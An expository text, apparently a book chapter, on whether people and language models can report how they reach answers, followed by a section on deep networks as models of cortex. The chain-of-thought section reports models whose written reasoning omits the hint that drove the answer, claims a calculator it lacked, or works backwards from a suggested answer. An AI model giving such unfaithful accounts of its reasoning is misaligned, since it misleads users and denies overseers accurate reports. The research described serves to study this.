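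Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a decision by judging which causes seem plausible, using ideas they share with everyone else, rather than by remembering how they made it. If so, an outsider should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application and judge the applicant. Five facts about the applicant varied, including whether they had excellent academic credentials and whether they had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how much each fact had affected their judgements. Observers who had not read the application predicted the effects from short descriptions of the facts.

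| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good credentials suggest it. But the observers' predictions were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that, to show awareness, a report must be more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows only the general situation.

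Each of these correlations is based on only five facts, so the exact values mean little. Critics who reanalysed the experiment concluded that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They argued that researchers should ask when people have such access, not whether they have it.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

In some patients, the half of the brain that produces speech has no access to the reason for an action. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two hemispheres. Afterwards, a picture shown on the left side of the patient's field of view reaches only the right hemisphere, which in most people can't produce speech.

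Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known split-brain test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a picture of a bird's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowstorm to the right. The patient's right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, then pointed to a related picture of a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, the patient said that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for explanations. However, split-brain patients are few and differ a lot from each other. One began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery.

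Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, created a similar situation for healthy people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when counting those they said afterwards they had noticed. They were no better at noticing swaps when the two faces looked very different.

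Three raters compared explanations of swapped and genuine choices without knowing which were which. They found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the explanations were. Some participants cited a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. Others still described their original choice, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Researchers could therefore identify particular explanations as false, which they could not do in the stocking and detergent experiments, but the results also show that some participants still remembered something about their original choice.

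The effect occurs with jams and teas as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), people chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again after the experimenters had secretly switched the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) note in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme had continued its work. An effect they call choice blindness made such a programme possible.

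### What people report well

People can still report a great deal about their own minds. Participants who received the wrong photograph could describe the face they were looking at. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people are often aware of the results of their thinking. Someone who recalls their mother's maiden name knows the name but can't say how they retrieved it.

People can probably also report a process when they carry out its steps deliberately. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can say that they carried a 1, because they had to keep track of it. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon defended reports that people give by thinking aloud as they work. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats them as Nisbett and Wilson's opponents in the dispute over verbal reports. Nisbett and Wilson asked people for their reasons after the event, even if only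 seconds later. They acknowledge that their studies don't rule out accurate reports when people pay close attention to their thinking or when an experimenter interrupts them partway through.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model can also generate the explanation that it carried the 1 when adding, and researchers can now look for that step inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

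They first trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. This network resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLP layers will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding the activity it receives. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

For a given text, the researchers put these features in place of the MLP units and added error terms to make up for any difference from the real model. They also copied the model's attention patterns and held them fixed. Each feature's direct effect on a later one is then a simple product:

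effect of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

These effects add up to the total input of feature t. The resulting diagram is an *attribution graph*, which can have millions of connections even for a short text. A computer removes the least influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes, which still explain about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. The researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

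The graph for 36 + 59 shows several paths working in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activating a feature for sums near 92. Another computes the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate is close enough to pick out 95, the one nearest to 92. This method is very different from the rotating angles in the small network that learned modular addition.

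Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing activity in the real model. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. The features for a sum near 92 remained mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

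The method's graphs show what information moves from one token to another, but not why the attention heads move it, and the error terms have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

### Why the model says it carried the 1

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They again traced how the model produced 95, this time within the longer conversation, and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method it described.

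A language model can give a plausible account of how it adds without having access to the mechanism because of how it is trained. Training adjusts its weights both to produce the right digits when it predicts the answer to a sum and to produce what people usually write when it predicts an explanation. People write about carrying, and ordinary text contains no information about how this particular model adds. A model that accurately described the parallel paths it uses to add would therefore do worse at predicting human explanations.

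Haiku's explanation fails the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, because anyone who learned arithmetic at school could have written it without knowing anything about the model. Even if Haiku did carry the 1, the explanation would be poor evidence that Haiku had access to its own computation.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Readers have more reason to trust these steps than an explanation given afterwards, because the steps become part of the model's input and can affect the answer. But they may leave out what determined the answer, or justify an answer the model had already reached.

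Lindsey and colleagues found examples of both reliable and unreliable reasoning in Haiku. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written steps suggested. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing.

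In a third case, the user suggested that the final answer to the cosine problem was 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Weakening the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. On the square-root problem, the model found that the root of 64 was 8 whatever answer was suggested.

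These three cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how often written reasoning is misleading. Researchers at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Like the students who had memorised word pairs, the models usually gave other reasons. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

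### Whether models notice an inserted concept

A model may have some access to its internal activity even if it can't explain how it adds. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets out four requirements for showing this. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must not get this information by reading its earlier words, which anyone could read. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. A model that says it is thinking about love only because something pushed it towards the word "love" would fail this last requirement.

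To test for access, Lindsey inserted concepts into models' activity. He recorded a model's activity in response to a question about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that stood for the concept. He then added this pattern to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what it was about. The model had to say it noticed something before it named the concept, so that it couldn't infer the concept from its own words.

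A success rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a model that always answered yes would detect every injection. The best results came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The results for Opus 4.1 were:

| Condition | Trials in which the model reported an injection |
|---|---|
| Concept inserted at the best layer and strength | About 20%, with the concept correctly named |
| Nothing inserted | 0 of 100 |
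| Random pattern inserted at four times the strength | 9 of 100 |

Inserting a concept might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested this by inserting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

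Someone who read only the conversation could not have known which concept Lindsey had inserted, so the model's successful reports meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard, although it failed on about four trials in five. Evidence for Lindsey's fourth requirement is only indirect. The model also embellished its reports, for example by calling an injection "overly intense", and the experiment does not show that such descriptions were accurate.

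Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models normally called the word an accident. But if he inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity before the forced answer, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Inserting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. The model seems to have checked a record of its earlier activity, which Lindsey had altered, but the reason it gave was still false.

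### What later experiments add

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected a moderate share of injections across many different prompts, with no false alarms. Models did this best when answering as the assistant that their later training had taught them to be. Macar, Yang and colleagues conclude that the ability comes largely from this later training, not from the initial training on text. Lindsey had likewise found that models with only the initial training identified injections no more often than their false-alarm rate would predict.

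Noticing an injection also seems easier than identifying it. In experiments, large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably say what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came sooner than correct ones. The models may have been detecting a disturbance and then guessing its content.

A report can also depend on a real internal state and still be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that are active by default and make it say it can't answer a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. When someone asks for a paper by a researcher whose name the model recognises, this can stop the model from refusing even if it doesn't know any of the researcher's papers. It may then invent one, with an apparent confidence that comes from the familiarity of the name.

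Training may improve some kinds of report. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that learned to report inserted concepts, including "volcano", which was not used in that training. The researchers could train it this way because they knew which concept they had inserted and could check each report. For most of what a model does, nobody knows what a correct report would be. To train Haiku to describe its own method of addition, for example, researchers would first have had to discover the two paths without relying on Haiku's own account.

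## Deep networks as models of cortex, and whether a fitted system has a short explanation

Neither people nor language models can reliably explain how they reach their answers, so researchers need other ways to explain a skill such as recognising a face. Many neuroscientists now use a trained network as a model of the brain. They give the network the same pictures, sounds or text as an animal or a person, and test whether its activity predicts the recorded brain activity. Critics object that nobody fully understands the network either. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026).

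### Predicting a cell from a network

The network usually learns an ordinary task first, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Researchers then freeze its weights, show it the images that a monkey saw, and take the activity z of one layer. For each cell they recorded in the monkey, they fit a weighted sum:

predicted response = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

They choose the weights that minimise

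Σ (measured response − predicted response)² + α Σ wᵢ²

This method is called *ridge regression*. The second term penalises large weights, which helps keep the fit from following noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to images researchers left out of the fit. For language, they use the words of a story instead of images, and often small blocks of tissue in a brain scan instead of cells.

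A cell's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next, so even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1. Suppose the part of a response that depends on the image has variance S, and the random part has variance N. Two recordings of the same images then have a correlation of r = S/(S + N), called the reliability. A perfect model would predict only the part that depends on the image, so its correlation with one recording would be √r. This limit is the *noise ceiling*, and researchers usually report scores as a share of it.

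*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) estimated ceilings for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the pathway that recognises objects, in two macaques. The monkeys had seen each of 100 test images about 30 times. The median ceiling was 0.71 in one monkey and 0.83 in the other, so a raw correlation of 0.5 would be 70% of the ceiling in the first and 60% in the second.

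### From 2014 to 2026

The approach became popular after 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects without using brain recordings. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, recount that the middle layers of such networks could model V4, an intermediate visual area, and the higher layers could model IT. The networks predicted neural recordings at least as well as models fitted directly to neural data.

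Researchers have since tested far more networks. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared over 600 of them on eight datasets, which ranged from electrodes in macaques to human brain scans and scalp recordings. They described the score S with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where X is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation, and the other letters are constants. As X grows, the term after the minus sign shrinks and the score levels off at E. All the datasets showed such a plateau. Adding training images helped more than adding parameters, and designs that scored very differently after a little training had similar scores after a lot.

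Adding more brain data helped most, raising the score by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the number of recorded responses used to fit the weights w. Training the network itself partly on brain data also helped on every dataset except a noisy set of scalp recordings.

The largest model of the human brain so far may be Meta's TRIBE v2, which predicts brain scans from the activity of existing video, audio and language networks. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, trained and tested it on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. In the dataset with the clearest recordings, its predictions for people it had not been trained on correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, twice the correlation for the median person's own scan. It also reproduced the results of classic experiments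 that locate brain areas for faces, places, bodies and written words.

A single person's scan contains noise and personal quirks that lower its correlation with the group, so a model that scores higher than the scan doesn't necessarily work more like a brain than another brain does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that the best image networks scored at least as high as comparisons between individual brains in almost every visual region, and that very different networks had similar scores. It concluded that such scores can't be used to distinguish between the best models.

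Neural responses in some areas remain hard to predict. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* fitted models to macaque cells and kept the cells whose predicted responses had a correlation above 0.4 with their average response. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 443 of 453 cells passed, but in V4 only 205 of 394 did.

### How a good score can mislead

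When features occur together in the test images, it is hard to tell which one a brain cell or a network detects. Suppose a researcher shows only photographs of empty rooms and of dogs in fields. A network that detects only outdoor scenes would perfectly predict a brain cell that detects only dogs. Testing on held-out photographs from the same set wouldn't expose the mistake, because every outdoor photograph contains a dog and no indoor one does, but adding a photograph of a dog indoors would.

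Specially designed stimuli can reveal gaps in a model that ordinary films do not. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested whether TRIBE v2 reproduces three well-established facts: early visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, primary auditory cortex contains a map of pitch, and an area called MT+ responds to motion. Strawa predicted beforehand that the visual map would be missing because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole picture.

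The map was indeed missing. Each half of a real brain responds mainly to the opposite side of the visual field, but the model's early visual cortex showed no significant preference for either side. The map of pitch was missing too, which the averaging can't explain. The preferred tones spanned only 0.14 octaves, compared with 2 octaves in a stand-in model to which Strawa had added a map to check the method. But the model's responses to motion were in the correct place. Of the 1% of points on the cortex that responded most to motion, 22% lay in MT+, which covers 0.42% of the surface.

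The fitting step is also very flexible. In their main comparison, Gokce and colleagues reduced each layer to 30,000 numbers, so each recorded cell has 30,000 weights, but their smallest dataset has only 135 images. Many different sets of weights would fit so few images exactly, and the penalty determines which set the fit produces. Testing on new images guards against memorised noise, but a network still gets full credit for any feature that the weights can assemble from its units.

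The fit therefore doesn't show which axes the brain uses. A cell might fire 10 spikes per second, or 20 when there is a dog. In the two-unit example from the start, the tilted units predict its firing rate perfectly with weights of 1.6 and 1.2, and so do the aligned units with weights of 2 and 0. The penalty is also the same, because 1.6² + 1.2² = 2². Tests that rotate the axes, like the one de Varda and colleagues used on language models, avoid this problem by comparing single axes.

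A model can also score high while missing a computation. In *Representation Biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe networks that learned two tasks perfectly from 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard one was to say whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks computed both answers from their last hidden layer with the same kind of weighted sum, but the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%.

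Variance is a poor guide to importance because later weights can amplify a low-variance signal. If a layer represents the easy answer as ±3 in one direction and the hard answer as ±1 in another, the easy answer accounts for 90% of the variance. An output unit can recover the hard answer just as well by using a weight three times as large.

Regression scores depend most on whatever varies most, so a model of the brain could score well by capturing only the easy features. Another common method, *representational similarity analysis*, measures how far apart a system's responses to different stimuli are, then compares those distances between two systems. By this measure, networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, while networks trained only on the hard task didn't look especially similar even to each other.

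Lampinen and colleagues say the bias arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first. Teaching the hard task first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. If brains have a similar bias, the last few percent of variance below the noise ceiling might reflect some of the most interesting computation.

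### Shrinking the model

Even a model with a perfect score might not explain much. In 2026 Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building large predictive models of human or mouse brains. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help them understand how brains work. Chirimuuta, who studied models of visual and motor cells, argues that researchers gave up some understanding to make them accurate. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that there is no fundamental trade-off between accuracy and understanding.

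Some predictive models can be made much smaller, which supports Crook and Kästner. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, built a model of macaque V4 with 60 million parameters, choosing new images to show the monkeys as the model improved. They then compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, and comparable accuracy. The compact models begin with similar filters but combine them in different ways. The team examined one model cell that detects dots and worked out a mechanism that experimenters can look for in real V4 cells. Models of V1 and IT also compressed well.

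A list of 12,000 numbers is not yet a short explanation, and it covers much less than the whole skill of recognising objects. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* achieved far less compression when it removed whole filters from models of brain scans, which shrank by a factor of only 1.2 to 2. Part of the reason may be that each point in a scan pools many cells, but the two studies also compressed their models differently.

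### From birdsong to the cortex

Bence Ölveczky, a biologist at Harvard University, began his career studying circuits he could explain. In *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, 2026), he recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. He could follow signals from the eye's light-sensitive cells to its ganglion cells, or from one song area of the bird's brain to the next. He could break a complicated computation into simple steps and explain each one by the properties of the neurons and their connections.

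He then turned to the cortex, where the same approach worked much less well. Many complex behaviours haven't been explained this way, and he now thinks that explaining them may require a different idea of understanding. His experience doesn't settle whether the cortex has no short explanation or has one that researchers haven't found. Several writers have given reasons to expect one or the other, or have suggested explaining something else instead.

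### Fitting without rules

Hasson and colleagues argue that brains and networks may have no compact rules to find. Suppose some data points lie on a parabola. Someone who works out its equation can predict points anywhere on the curve. A network with many parameters can fit the points closely and predict well between them, but it fails beyond their range. If experience is dense and varied enough, almost every new situation lies between familiar ones, and a system can do well without finding the underlying rules.

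Hasson and colleagues use the example of FaceNet, a network with 140 million parameters. After training on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, it could recognise people it had never seen. The researchers expect it would do worse on East Asian faces if its training pictures showed only Western ones, much as people often do with faces from unfamiliar groups.

This view helps researchers predict where a system will fail and suggests adding the missing examples to fix it. It also implies that the system can't perform reliably far outside the range of its experience. It doesn't predict which two faces the network will confuse. Dense training also doesn't prove that a system has no rules. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied was trained on 30% of all possible sums, spread over the whole table, and still learned an algorithm that can be written in one line.

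### Explaining the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining a network by its objective, learning rule and architecture. They argue that the learned weights are hard to compress because most of the information in them comes from the world, and much of the world is arbitrary. No short theory would produce what adults know about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones.

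Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison works, because atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and still show the effects of events near birth.

The instructions for building a brain must be much shorter than a description of the finished one. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, many of them redundant. Hasson and colleagues estimate that the brain has over 100 trillion synapses, which leaves at most about one bit of DNA for every 17,000 synapses. Genes therefore can't set each synapse separately, and rules for growth and learning must determine most of the wiring.

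Engineers can improve an artificial network by changing its design or training, but nobody fully knows how a brain develops and learns. Xaq Pitkow, a neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Transmitter (2025) that the brain may approximate gradient descent but doesn't use it, and that researchers can't yet measure what the brain does instead.

Learning may also explain less of the brain than of a network. The Transmitter's *Reverse engineering neural circuits* presents Mitchell and Behrens's view that much more of the brain than most people think consists of specialised cells connected in fixed patterns. Tracing a circuit's parts has worked best for circuits like these, including the fly's compass.

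Jessica Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* objects to requiring explanations to be compact. She argues that the true explanation of a behaviour may be complicated, and that scientists come to find a theory intelligible as they develop better tools and concepts. She quotes a passage that compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer that always reads zero.

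### The constraints of a hard task

Cao and Yamins also look to the task for an explanation, but make a stronger claim. They picture all possible settings of a network as a landscape whose height shows how well each setting performs. If there are many distant peaks, which one evolution or training reached is largely an accident. If there is only one peak, or all the high peaks are similar, any system that does the task well must have certain features. The task then explains why the brain has those features, even if nobody can write a short formula for them.

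Cao and Yamins's main evidence is that networks trained only to recognise objects predicted the responses of cells in V4 and IT. They say this would be a kind of miracle if the task and architecture had nothing to do with how the visual system came to be as it is. They compare this success to how the speed of light followed from Maxwell's equations, which physicists had derived from measurements of electricity and magnetism.

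If a hard task has few solutions, networks of different designs should become more alike as they improve. The scores that Gokce and colleagues measured do converge, but they would also converge if linear prediction gave similar scores to different solutions. *Only Brains Align with Brains* interprets the evidence in this second way. Stricter comparisons would help decide between the two explanations.

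The answer may also depend on the level of description. The working circuits that Prinz and colleagues simulated all produced the lobster's stomach rhythm, but with very different synapses and ion channels. A task can determine what a circuit must do without determining the properties of its parts. Physical limits may narrow the options. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological details restrict which algorithms a brain can use, and can help researchers infer the algorithm from recordings. Energy use, which Whittington and colleagues studied, is one such detail.

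This kind of explanation is most useful for ruling out models that can't do the task. It also predicts in general terms what a successful system will contain. It is little help in repairing a particular brain or network, because a damaged system is no longer a good solution to the task.

### Whether parts that read each other are readable

A more optimistic argument is that a unit is useful only if later units can use its output, and those units do little more than add up weighted inputs. Every part also has to keep working while the others change during training. If the code were badly tangled, a small improvement in one place would disrupt many others, and learning would be slow. Systems that are easy to optimise should therefore tend to use codes that are simple to decode, and a researcher should be able to decode them too.

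Early brain stimulation experiments give this some support. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found that electric current in certain regions of a rat's brain rewarded the rat and changed its behaviour. Their electrodes were far larger than the circuits they affected, and they had no theory of the code those circuits used. Something about how the brain is arranged allowed a crude tool to have a specific and useful effect.

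The argument also implies that simple probes will often work on trained networks, as one did when Smith and colleagues used it to detect harmful requests. But a person may be unable to describe a signal that a probe can decode, because a later unit needs only suitable weights to use it. The output weights of Nguyen's multiplication network, for example, could use hidden units that looked patternless to researchers until Nguyen relabelled the numbers. Thompson's evolved chip is a more extreme case, because its parts relied on tiny delays that its circuit diagram didn't show.

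### Why a system has a trait, and what it will do next

An explanation of why a system has some trait can be correct without predicting how the system will respond to a new input. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 fly models with the same wiring, objective and learning rule, but one neuron's preferred direction of motion differed between models. Someone who knew all three could explain why the models detect motion, but couldn't predict how that neuron would respond to a rising edge in any particular model.

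Large predictive models have the opposite weakness. TRIBE v2 can predict how the brain will respond to a film that no scanned subject has watched, but it doesn't explain why. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that such models don't directly explain how receptors, or the balance between excitation and inhibition, generate the activity they predict. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* asks whether anyone will find a description of these models as compact as Newton's laws, which can explain why a person on a spinning chair speeds up when they pull in their arms.

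Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends treating AI models as biologists treat laboratory animals, by altering them and studying the effects. An explanation found this way is only a hypothesis about the brain. To test it, researchers must find a stimulus for which it and competing explanations predict different responses, then record how real cells respond to it.
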